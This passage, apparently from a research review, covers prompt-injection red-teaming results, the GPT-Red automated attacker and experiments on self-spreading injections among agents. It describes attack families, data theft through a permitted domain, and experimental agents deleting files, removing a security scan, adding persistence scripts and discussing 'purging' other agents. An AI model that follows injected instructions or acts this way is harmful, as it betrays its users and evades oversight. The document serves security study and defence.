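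Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. They varied the harness, the model and the programming language, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

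Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. Voting does little about a mistake that two of the three share. At the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups.

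Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a broader test, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

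Models' errors are also correlated outside code. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Part of the excess may reflect the questions, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept mistakes it would have made itself. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

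These measurements suggest that a second model is worth having as a checker, preferably one from another developer, but that multiplying the two models' error rates is not a reliable way to estimate how often both fail. Checkers provide less protection against an attacker, who can search for an input that they all miss.

### Whether accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant prompted the book. The first property is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties. A university is complex but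 loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disables another. Perrow called serious accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. He also warned that safety devices add complexity.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that had very few disasters where many would be expected. They credited constant training, spare capacity, open reporting of small mistakes and a habit of letting the person closest to a problem decide. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt operations. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's fitted better.

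The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and a long run without disasters is compatible with both views. The Berkeley group also chose organisations for their good records, so their studies can't show how often the same habits fail elsewhere.

For agents, the theories at least point to different things to check. A company has built a tightly coupled system if one agent reads invoices, a second updates the accounts and a third pays suppliers, all within seconds. Delaying payment by a day would loosen the coupling. The Berkeley group's remedies depend on people who have time to notice trouble and authority to stop it, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can intervene, and that failures between organisations may lie outside any one organisation's controls. Unlike an aircraft carrier, which has a single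 captain, a payment between companies usually has no one in charge of both the agent that sends the invoice and the agent that pays it.

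## Attack tests on single agents

Estimating how far an attack would spread requires knowing how often it succeeds against one agent. Most figures for this come from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI developers red-team their models before release and publish the results in system cards, which are documents on each model's abilities and risks. The attack success rates in those cards fell steeply during 2026. But they can range from zero to well over half for a single model, depending on the agent's job, the number of tries and the safeguards around it.

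### How a test is built

To test the email assistant, a red team might give it an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's messages, and place a malicious message among them. The attacker needs a goal with a clear outcome, such as making the assistant forward a contract to an outside address, so that a program can check whether the contract was sent. A good test also checks whether the assistant finished the summary, because an agent that stops work at anything odd would be useless even though it resisted every attack.

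The testers also decide whether to switch on the safeguards that surround the model in the finished product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes two layers that an attack has to get past. Probes check what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. An optional setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

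The number of attempts matters just as much, and the attack success rate can be measured per attempt or per scenario. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With safeguards off and extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before acting), 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios, or about a third. The rate per attempt is more useful to someone who expects a single malicious email, and the rate per scenario to someone whose attacker can keep sending them.

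Testers can replay a list of known attacks, recruit people to invent new ones, or have another AI model revise its attacks until one works. Many attacks fall into a few families. Some are written to look like a message from the user or an administrator, and others like the model's own private reasoning. Some include a statement that the agent's task is finished, so that it will start a new one. Others are placed inside a document that looks like a harmless skill.

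### Fixed lists and public competitions

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became the standard early benchmark. It combines 97 everyday tasks with planted instructions to make 629 test cases. Public competitions then produced far more attacks. In 2025 Gray Swan, which sells automated attack tools, ran one in which participants attacked 22 agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that more than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 30.

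These tests soon became too easy for newer models. Anthropic has retired the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the 2025 competition, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older injection tests for the same reason.

A model that scores near-perfectly on a fixed list of attacks may resist attacks in general, or only those on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using methods that included reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), automated search and human effort. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these adaptive attacks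 succeeded.

The original figures were correct, but only for attackers who had never adapted to the defence. The 12 defences were mostly research prototypes protecting models that are now old, so the 90% figure is a poor guide to the security of a product sold in late 2026. The lasting lesson is that a low attack success rate means much more if the attacker could study the system under test and adapt to it. Anthropic cites the paper to explain why it no longer relies on fixed lists of attacks.

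### Anthropic's results

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted attacks in a restricted coding setting but not when it controlled a screen. VentureBeat reported that the attack success rate in the screen-control setting after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages are less precise than they look, because they equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's screen-control test in July had 14 scenarios. If the February test had the same number, the safeguards protected three of the 11 scenarios that the attacker could otherwise break.

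The results had changed by July. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. Extended thinking was on in every case. The safeguards in the last column are probes for coding and screen control, and auto mode for the browser.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
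| Screen control | 200 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The improvement from one model to the next is too large and consistent to be luck, but the individual figures are rough. In the screen-control test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as a third. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in that one scenario, where the success rate was about one in 13. In the coding test, the number of scenarios in which attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded rose from 8 to 11 when the probes were switched on. That rise is probably noise, since the probes slightly reduced the success rate per attempt, so a gap of two or three scenarios between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

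With auto mode on, Opus 5 withstood the attacks in all 129 scenarios of the browser test, a result The Decoder reported as a possible solution to prompt injection. Without safeguards, attackers broke 11 scenarios, or 15 with extended thinking off. Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. In this test, then, the software around the model accounts for much of the protection. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where customers always have the probes, so the figures without safeguards overstate their risk. However, the zero applies only to customers who turn auto mode on, and the browser results don't cover the probes without auto mode.

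More capable models aren't reliably safer. Without safeguards, 0.93% of browser attack attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 29.7% against Mythos 5, a larger model. More reasoning doesn't consistently help either. Extended thinking cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in the coding test, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test.

Anthropic argues that these tests favour the attacker, who gets many tries and can optimise against the exact scenarios. A real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is fair for the screen-control test but weaker for the coding test, where Gray Swan's attack tool, Shade, developed its attacks against earlier models and then reused them on Opus 5. The attacks were tailored to the scenarios but not to the new model, so they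 fall short of the standard in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and some of the improvement may come from the attacks being outdated. Anthropic used to report results from a live contest in which people attacked its newest model for rewards, but in July it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5.

Gray Swan's newer benchmark allows some comparison between companies. It has 28 scenarios of indirect injection, with harmful goals such as stealing data, deleting it or moving money. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. The probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, was at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Anthropic tested Claude without its extra safeguards and the other models through their public interfaces, which may include some, so the set-up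 did not obviously favour Claude. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, and Anthropic warns against comparing it with the other models.

### GPT-Red, an attacker built by training

OpenAI tests its models with GPT‑Red, an attacker model that it trained through self-play reinforcement learning, in which models improve by competing against each other (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). GPT‑Red trains alongside a varied group of defender models on a large set of realistic scenarios. Each scenario defines what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or the output of a tool.

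GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the defender's response and tries again. It earns a reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Once defenders have learned to resist one kind of attack, that kind no longer earns GPT-Red a reward, so it has to find another. OpenAI gave this training as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a product. By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that criminals can't get access to its skills.

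OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the arena of a public competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the human testers did so in 13%. Because a single success is enough for a scenario to count, this measure favours whichever side makes more attempts, which is easier for a program. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the results of a human competition can badly underestimate what an automated attacker would achieve.

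OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on an agent in actual use. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run small businesses, had installed a vending machine in OpenAI's office, with an agent called Vendy managing its stock and prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see the tool calls its attacks produced. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

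The sums were small, but GPT-Red had practiced in a private simulation, as a real attacker could. An outsider would need to build their own simulation and might not see the tool calls as clearly. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to those responsible, who were testing new safeguards in July.

In another trial, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, in ten data-theft scenarios that were not in GPT-Red's training. It succeeded in more scenarios, and used less text, than an ordinary GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had instructed to act as an attacker. GPT-Red's special training therefore improved its attacks beyond what general ability provided.

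### What the training did for OpenAI's models

GPT-Red is meant to produce attacks that later models can learn to resist. OpenAI has used earlier versions in training since GPT-5.3, and the finished version for GPT-5.6. An early version discovered the attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

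The employee has no reason to attack her own email assistant, so her risk comes from indirect injections. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on those 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). That is about 75 times its failure rate on direct injections.

OpenAI has since published results for three later models. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from its September card, and those for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). 鲍 summarised the update for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that each model resisted, such as 99.99% and 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, which the table converts to failure rates.

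| Model | Direct injections, failures | Indirect injections, failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Attacks of this quality would still hijack GPT-6 Sol 2.87% of the time. Few real attack emails are likely to be this well made, but attackers may well build tools like GPT-Red eventually.

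Another problem is that OpenAI both trained and tested these models on GPT-Red's attacks, though the tests used settings kept out of the training. A model might learn the habits of that one attacker. Gray Swan's benchmark provides a check because its attacks came from elsewhere. On OpenAI's hardest direct test, GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model of four months earlier. But in Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan attacks, the attack success rate against it within 15 tries was 20.0%, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Resistance to direct attacks had evidently not carried over to indirect ones from another source.

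On a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 tries fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's approach works on attacks it did not generate. However, OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

### More attacks can teach less

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a small experiment, published in November 2026, that suggests how training on attacks can go wrong. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

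The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable. The most successful attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool that finds a working trick reuses it on task after task with new wording, so the model learns to resist that trick and little else. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but these compared wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could pass the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the researchers' measure, neither collection of attacks became much more varied after the early stages.

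Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers had picked ones on which simple attacks already worked. The pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The finding doesn't show that GPT-Red has the same fault. In self-play, the attacker gets no reward for a trick that defenders have mastered, which should push it towards new ones. Still, the finding means that the number of attacks a company has trained or tested its agent on is a poor guide to how well the agent will resist a new one.

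The same researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that sorts attacks by technique and gives the attack tool a larger reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original, so its resistance did not come from giving up on tasks.

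### Tests by outsiders

Some outside tests have found much higher attack success rates than the developers' own tests. Promptfoo, which sells red-teaming software, found that attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over conversations of several turns, according to VentureBeat. But these attacks were jailbreaks, and a stranger who sends an agent one email doesn't have a conversation like that with it, so the 78.5% isn't a hijacking rate.

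PromptArmor, a company that assesses the security of AI products, attacked Claude Cowork within days of its launch. Its researchers hid instructions in a file that looked like a skill and put it in a folder the agent could read. The agent then sent confidential files out through Anthropic's own web address, which the sandbox permitted. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. PromptArmor gave no success rate, but it found a weakness that a test of the model alone could miss, because the sandbox's settings let the files out.

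Willison describes an outside test with a better result for the developers, a public challenge to extract a secret by emailing an agent that ran on Opus 4.6. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although the volume of mail got the agent's Google account suspended. Attackers often beat the same model when it controlled a screen, but the email agent had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails, and it only had to protect one secret. Many entrants were also probably less skilled than an optimised attack program. Willison concluded that the developers' training makes these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

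All these testers have a commercial interest in their results. Alarming figures help security vendors win customers, while reassuring ones help AI developers. Gray Swan's interests are more mixed because it works with the companies whose models it ranks. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but they affect which ones are published. When VentureBeat compared the cards available in February 2026, only Anthropic broke down attack success rates by setting and number of attempts. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google said that Gemini 3 had improved on earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

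### One model, many scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate varies widely with the test. It fails on 3.77% of OpenAI's indirect attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, its failure rate within 15 tries is 20.0% with the attack set that Anthropic used and 27.0% with OpenAI's larger set. In another OpenAI test, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board whose posts encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra followed them in none. These figures are accurate for their own tests, but they don't give the chance that a malicious email to an agent running on Sol will succeed.

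Two tests can even rank the same models in opposite order. Among the three versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol.

The models may also notice that they are in a test. 鲍 reports that OpenAI found more intelligent models increasingly recognise test settings and sometimes mistake an obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. That finding concerned tests of whether models respect restrictions, but it could apply to attack tests too. A model that is more suspicious in a test than in real use would get too good a score. Fixed scenarios also leave out whatever their designers did not think of, such as an unusual tool or a permission that somebody forgot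 to remove.

The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November, less than eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month. Given the trend, new flagship models are probably at least as hard to hijack as the ones they replace, but Mythos 5 did poorly in the browser without safeguards, which is a reason to test each new model.

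Old and cheap models are still in use. The free version of ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 Luna in October, and Luna's failure rate on indirect injections is 20 times Astra's. Companies that run agents all day have a reason to choose cheaper models, because each task can take many model calls. Even when a customer selects Opus 5, Anthropic passes requests flagged by certain safety classifiers to Opus 4.8. Attackers beat Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios when it had no safeguards.

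## Laboratory experiments on spread between agents

A self-replicating prompt injection spreads only if one agent copies it and the next agent follows it, and tests on single agents rarely cover either step. Since 2024, researchers have connected agents in small networks to see how far an attack or a mistake spreads.

### The first worms for agents

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the first well-known example, Morris II, in 2024 and named it after a worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. According to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, they worked at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit, and tested the worm on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA.

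The researchers targeted an email assistant that keeps past messages in a searchable store and adds relevant ones to the model's context when it drafts a reply. A malicious email stayed in the store until a search retrieved it. The model then repeated the attack in its reply, which was saved in the next user's store. The researchers used this loop to send spam and steal personal data.

Later that year, Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* extended the attack to teams of agents working on one task. The injected text spread through the agents' messages to each other. Each agent did its part of the attack and passed the text on, so an agent that could read files could collect data for another that could send it out. Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the attack spread even when agents did not share all their messages.

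These attacks, like Agent Smith's doctored image, relied on memory systems that store whatever comes in, word for word. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software therefore did much of the copying. A developer could prevent this kind of spread by changing how memory works. Spread would be harder to prevent if the attack persuaded agents to pass it on.

### Six coding agents

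Papadopoulos and colleagues, all at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, tested this kind of persuasion in August 2026. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on.

Six agents shared a sandbox and a list of programming tasks. Five of them could write files, run commands, send each other private messages and keep notes in a memory file. The researchers infected the sixth by putting the idea, and the aim of spreading it, into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives a model before anything else. This agent could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns.

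The researchers tried two ideas they considered mostly benign, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. After Claude models refused to write the infecting instructions, Kimi K2.5, an open model, rewrote them over about nine generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

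At the end of a run, the harness notified each of the other five agents that its context was about to be wiped and gave it a last turn to save what mattered. Another AI model then scored the agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the idea, counted as an infection. This standard is strict, but it measures what agents write down. DeepSeek V3.2 scored as uninfected by the AI welfare idea because it did not write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

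The idea of AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread much more widely. In one run, Haiku agents began to design software for translating whale calls and planned to write to whale researchers, though they had no email access.

Some agents that adopted the harmful ideas also acted on them. In one of 20 trials of the AI dominance idea, Gemini agents dropped their work and tried to write to the server that holds their cloud machine's settings. More often, they added scripts that would preserve the idea after a restart. They also discussed isolating or "purging" agents that had not joined them.

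Adoption depended heavily on which agents could message each other. In the first version, the infected agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, which had to pass the idea on to the rest. Adoption was low in the second version because the go-between usually failed to do this. This may be partly because the researchers had optimised the instructions for the first version, where the infected agent did much of the spreading itself. The first version is therefore good evidence that one agent can persuade others, but weak evidence that those agents will spread the idea further.

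### A chain of agents with wiped memory

Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore built a second test, in which an infected agent talked with a clean one for ten turns each. If the clean agent became infected, it went on to talk with others. The harness wiped the conversation after each meeting, so an attack survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. The set-up imitated OpenClaw, including its "soul" file, an editable part of the system prompt that describes the agent's character and goals.

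Following every new infection would soon have required too many runs, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step and divided them evenly among the newly infected agents. The share of clean agents that caught the infection estimates the chance of transmission per meeting.

Ideas changed as agents passed them on. After several steps, a message about American dominance had become one about the importance of the Linux systems the agents ran on. Infection rates didn't fall as the original content faded, so diluted versions could keep spreading after the attacker's idea was gone. The versions that lasted contained instructions to copy them word for word.

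The researchers also tried attacks that asked for an action:

- creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency
- altering a programming tool so that it marks the user's files
- deleting files from the user's home directory
- running an installation script from an unknown source

All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the infection rate stayed roughly level after a small early drop. An attack designed to steal secrets had some success on Gemini but never spread on Haiku.

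How often an infected agent spread the attack depended heavily on where it had saved it. Among infected agents, 88% had the attack in the soul file, and they infected the other agent in 55% of meetings. The remaining 12% had it in another file and infected the other agent in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Overall, about 50% of meetings led to infection, so under these conditions an outbreak would grow if each infected agent met more than two clean ones before somebody repaired it. An agent that cannot edit its own standing instructions should spread the attack much less often.

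Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these attacks. Even the first agent, which the researchers had infected by hand, removed the attack from its soul file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its soul file was blank. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the AI dominance idea in the coding test, was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to resist better, but general ability did not reliably predict resistance.

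### Harmful content and a short warning

Harmful attacks spread less than harmless ideas because they must not only interest every agent in the chain but also overcome its training to refuse harmful requests. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that developers' work against jailbreaks also helps against mind viruses.

Whether a model spreads content seems to depend on how harmful the content looks. Haiku never spread an openly harmful ideology, but it did spread the instruction to delete a user's files, which the attack presented as tidying up after a previous user.

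The researchers then added a paragraph to the clean agents' soul files warning them about self-spreading ideas. Infections almost disappeared and stayed rare when the researchers evolved new attacks against the warned agents. In many runs, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its own file.

This is an impressive result for one paragraph of text, but the attacker was weak. The researchers describe their evolutionary method as adequate for the experiments but not optimised, and they did not use the best known jailbreaks. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences with near-perfect scores often fail against stronger attackers. The warning is still worth using because it is easy to add, but its success here doesn't justify leaving out other protections.

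Ordinary work also slowed the spread. Infected agents with tasks often kept working on their project files and didn't pass the attack on. Agents with no task and a blank soul file were the easiest to infect. A strong personality didn't protect agents. One that was playing a pirate installed the software and promised, in character, to pass the instructions on.

Many of the evolved attacks used similar language about consciousness, resonance and survival after a memory wipe. Much of this came from the tendencies of the model that wrote them, since its first drafts had the same themes before any selection. Removing the themes made the harmful attacks less effective on average, but some attacks without them still spread well. A filter for mystical language might therefore catch only careless attackers.

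The researchers conclude that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk". A working attack takes effort to create and may fail on another model. Attackers also often have easier options. In a typical team of coding agents, taking over one agent gives the attacker access to the machine they all share, so the attacker doesn't need to infect the rest. On a social network, an attacker can flood the site with posts.

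The risk of spread could grow if companies give their agents separate roles and access rights. An outsider might then have direct access only to the agent that answers customers, and would have to pass an attack through several others to reach the one that makes payments. Cleanup could also be difficult, because a few agents left infected could reinfect the rest.

### Single copying steps in OpenAI's simulations

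OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist* on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the injections on 27 June, during experiments with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses to train its models. OpenAI had given the attacker the additional goal of making the target model repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it.

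The attacks worked through email, files, code comments and the workplace chat service Slack. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, an attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini found the email and file attacks, which fooled a target also based on GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack example, GPT-5.5 was both attacker and target.

In the simplest case, a user asked an agent to answer an email about a training session. The email contained hidden instructions, and the agent replied in a language the attacker had chosen and copied the instructions into its reply. In a second case, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In a third, an agent removed a security scan from a build script, the file that tells a computer how to assemble a program. The Slack attack led an agent through a series of messages until it sent its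 own messages and reposted the injected instructions.

Each example shows one agent making one copy. OpenAI did not show a second agent reading that copy and making another, and it saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The email example is also limited as a worm, because a reply goes back to the person who sent the attack. To reach someone new, the agent would have to forward the message or reply to a thread with other people on it.

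The post still adds to *Mind Viruses* because its attack arrived as content during an ordinary task, as a stranger's email would, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues infected the first agent by hand. Together the two studies cover entry, copying and onward spread, but neither follows one attack through all three stages. OpenAI now includes self-replication among GPT-Red's training goals and expects later models to resist it better.

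Researcher Håkon Måløy has also demonstrated copying in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word (Willison, 2026, *AI Worming through Word*). Måløy hid instructions in a document that a user might give Copilot as source material. Copilot could then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it, so the new document could spread them too. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but no available measure covered the whole class of attack. The worm moves only when somebody uses an infected document to write another, so it would probably spread at the pace of office work, and people might not notice it for a long time.

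The term "AI worm" can also mean a program that uses an AI model to break into ordinary computers. Researchers produced a prototype in June 2026, and Anthropic published work on household devices in October. Here the attacker uses the model, and the victim doesn't need to have an agent. The relevant defences are therefore software updates, strong passwords and separated networks, not protection against prompt injection. One objection is that such a worm must either carry a model, which takes computing power that most household devices lack, or contact one over the internet, where the model's supplier may notice and block it.

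### Mistakes that become agreed facts

Agents can also pass on an error that nobody intended as an attack. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how one false claim becomes a group's shared belief by planting it in a team of agents and tracking which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim or reached a conclusion that depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim in order to reject it.

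Their model resembles the epidemic equations, except that it follows each agent separately. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that one misled agent convinces a reader in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the error. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads convinces it.

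An error tends to grow at first if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. In a group of five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted the probabilities β and δ to their observations of four kinds of network.

| Network | β | δ | Share of agents with the error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
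| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh, with no centre | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The δ column is the most worrying. By this estimate, agents dropped the error in at most 2.5% of rounds, so almost any rate of transmission was enough for it to grow. With the mesh's values, βρ/δ for a group of five would be about 59. The mesh also shows that more connections can make up for less persuasive agents. Each misled agent was less convincing than in the other networks, and the error accumulated more slowly, but it still reached nearly every agent.

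The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers adjusted two numbers to match each rising curve. A harder test would be to predict the spread in a network the model had not seen. The researchers also planted the error, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes by themselves, but it suggests that teams can be poor at correcting them.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied failures that nobody had planted. They collected more than 1,600 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent systems. Experts analyzed 150 traces to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, and an AI model then helped label the larger collection.

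The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent repeats a finished step or doesn't know when to stop. Others arise between agents, as when one withholds information or ignores what another tells it. The rest involve checking the work, such as ending a task too early or approving a wrong result.

Many of these failures are mundane, and not all of them involve contagion. Making agents rely more on each other's messages could help when an agent ignores the others, but it could make things worse when an agent accepts everything it reads. The traces help identify what goes wrong, but they come from older models on test tasks, so the failure frequencies are a poor guide to current products.

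### From staged networks to real ones

A failure among several agents may not be caused by their interaction. *SoK*, which reviews 197 works on multi-agent security, recommends removing the link between agents where possible and checking whether the failure persists. If it does, the weakness is in single agents. By that standard, OpenAI's examples show a weakness in one agent that could matter in a network. The chain in *Mind Viruses* is stronger evidence of spread, because agents late in the chain had no contact with the first one.

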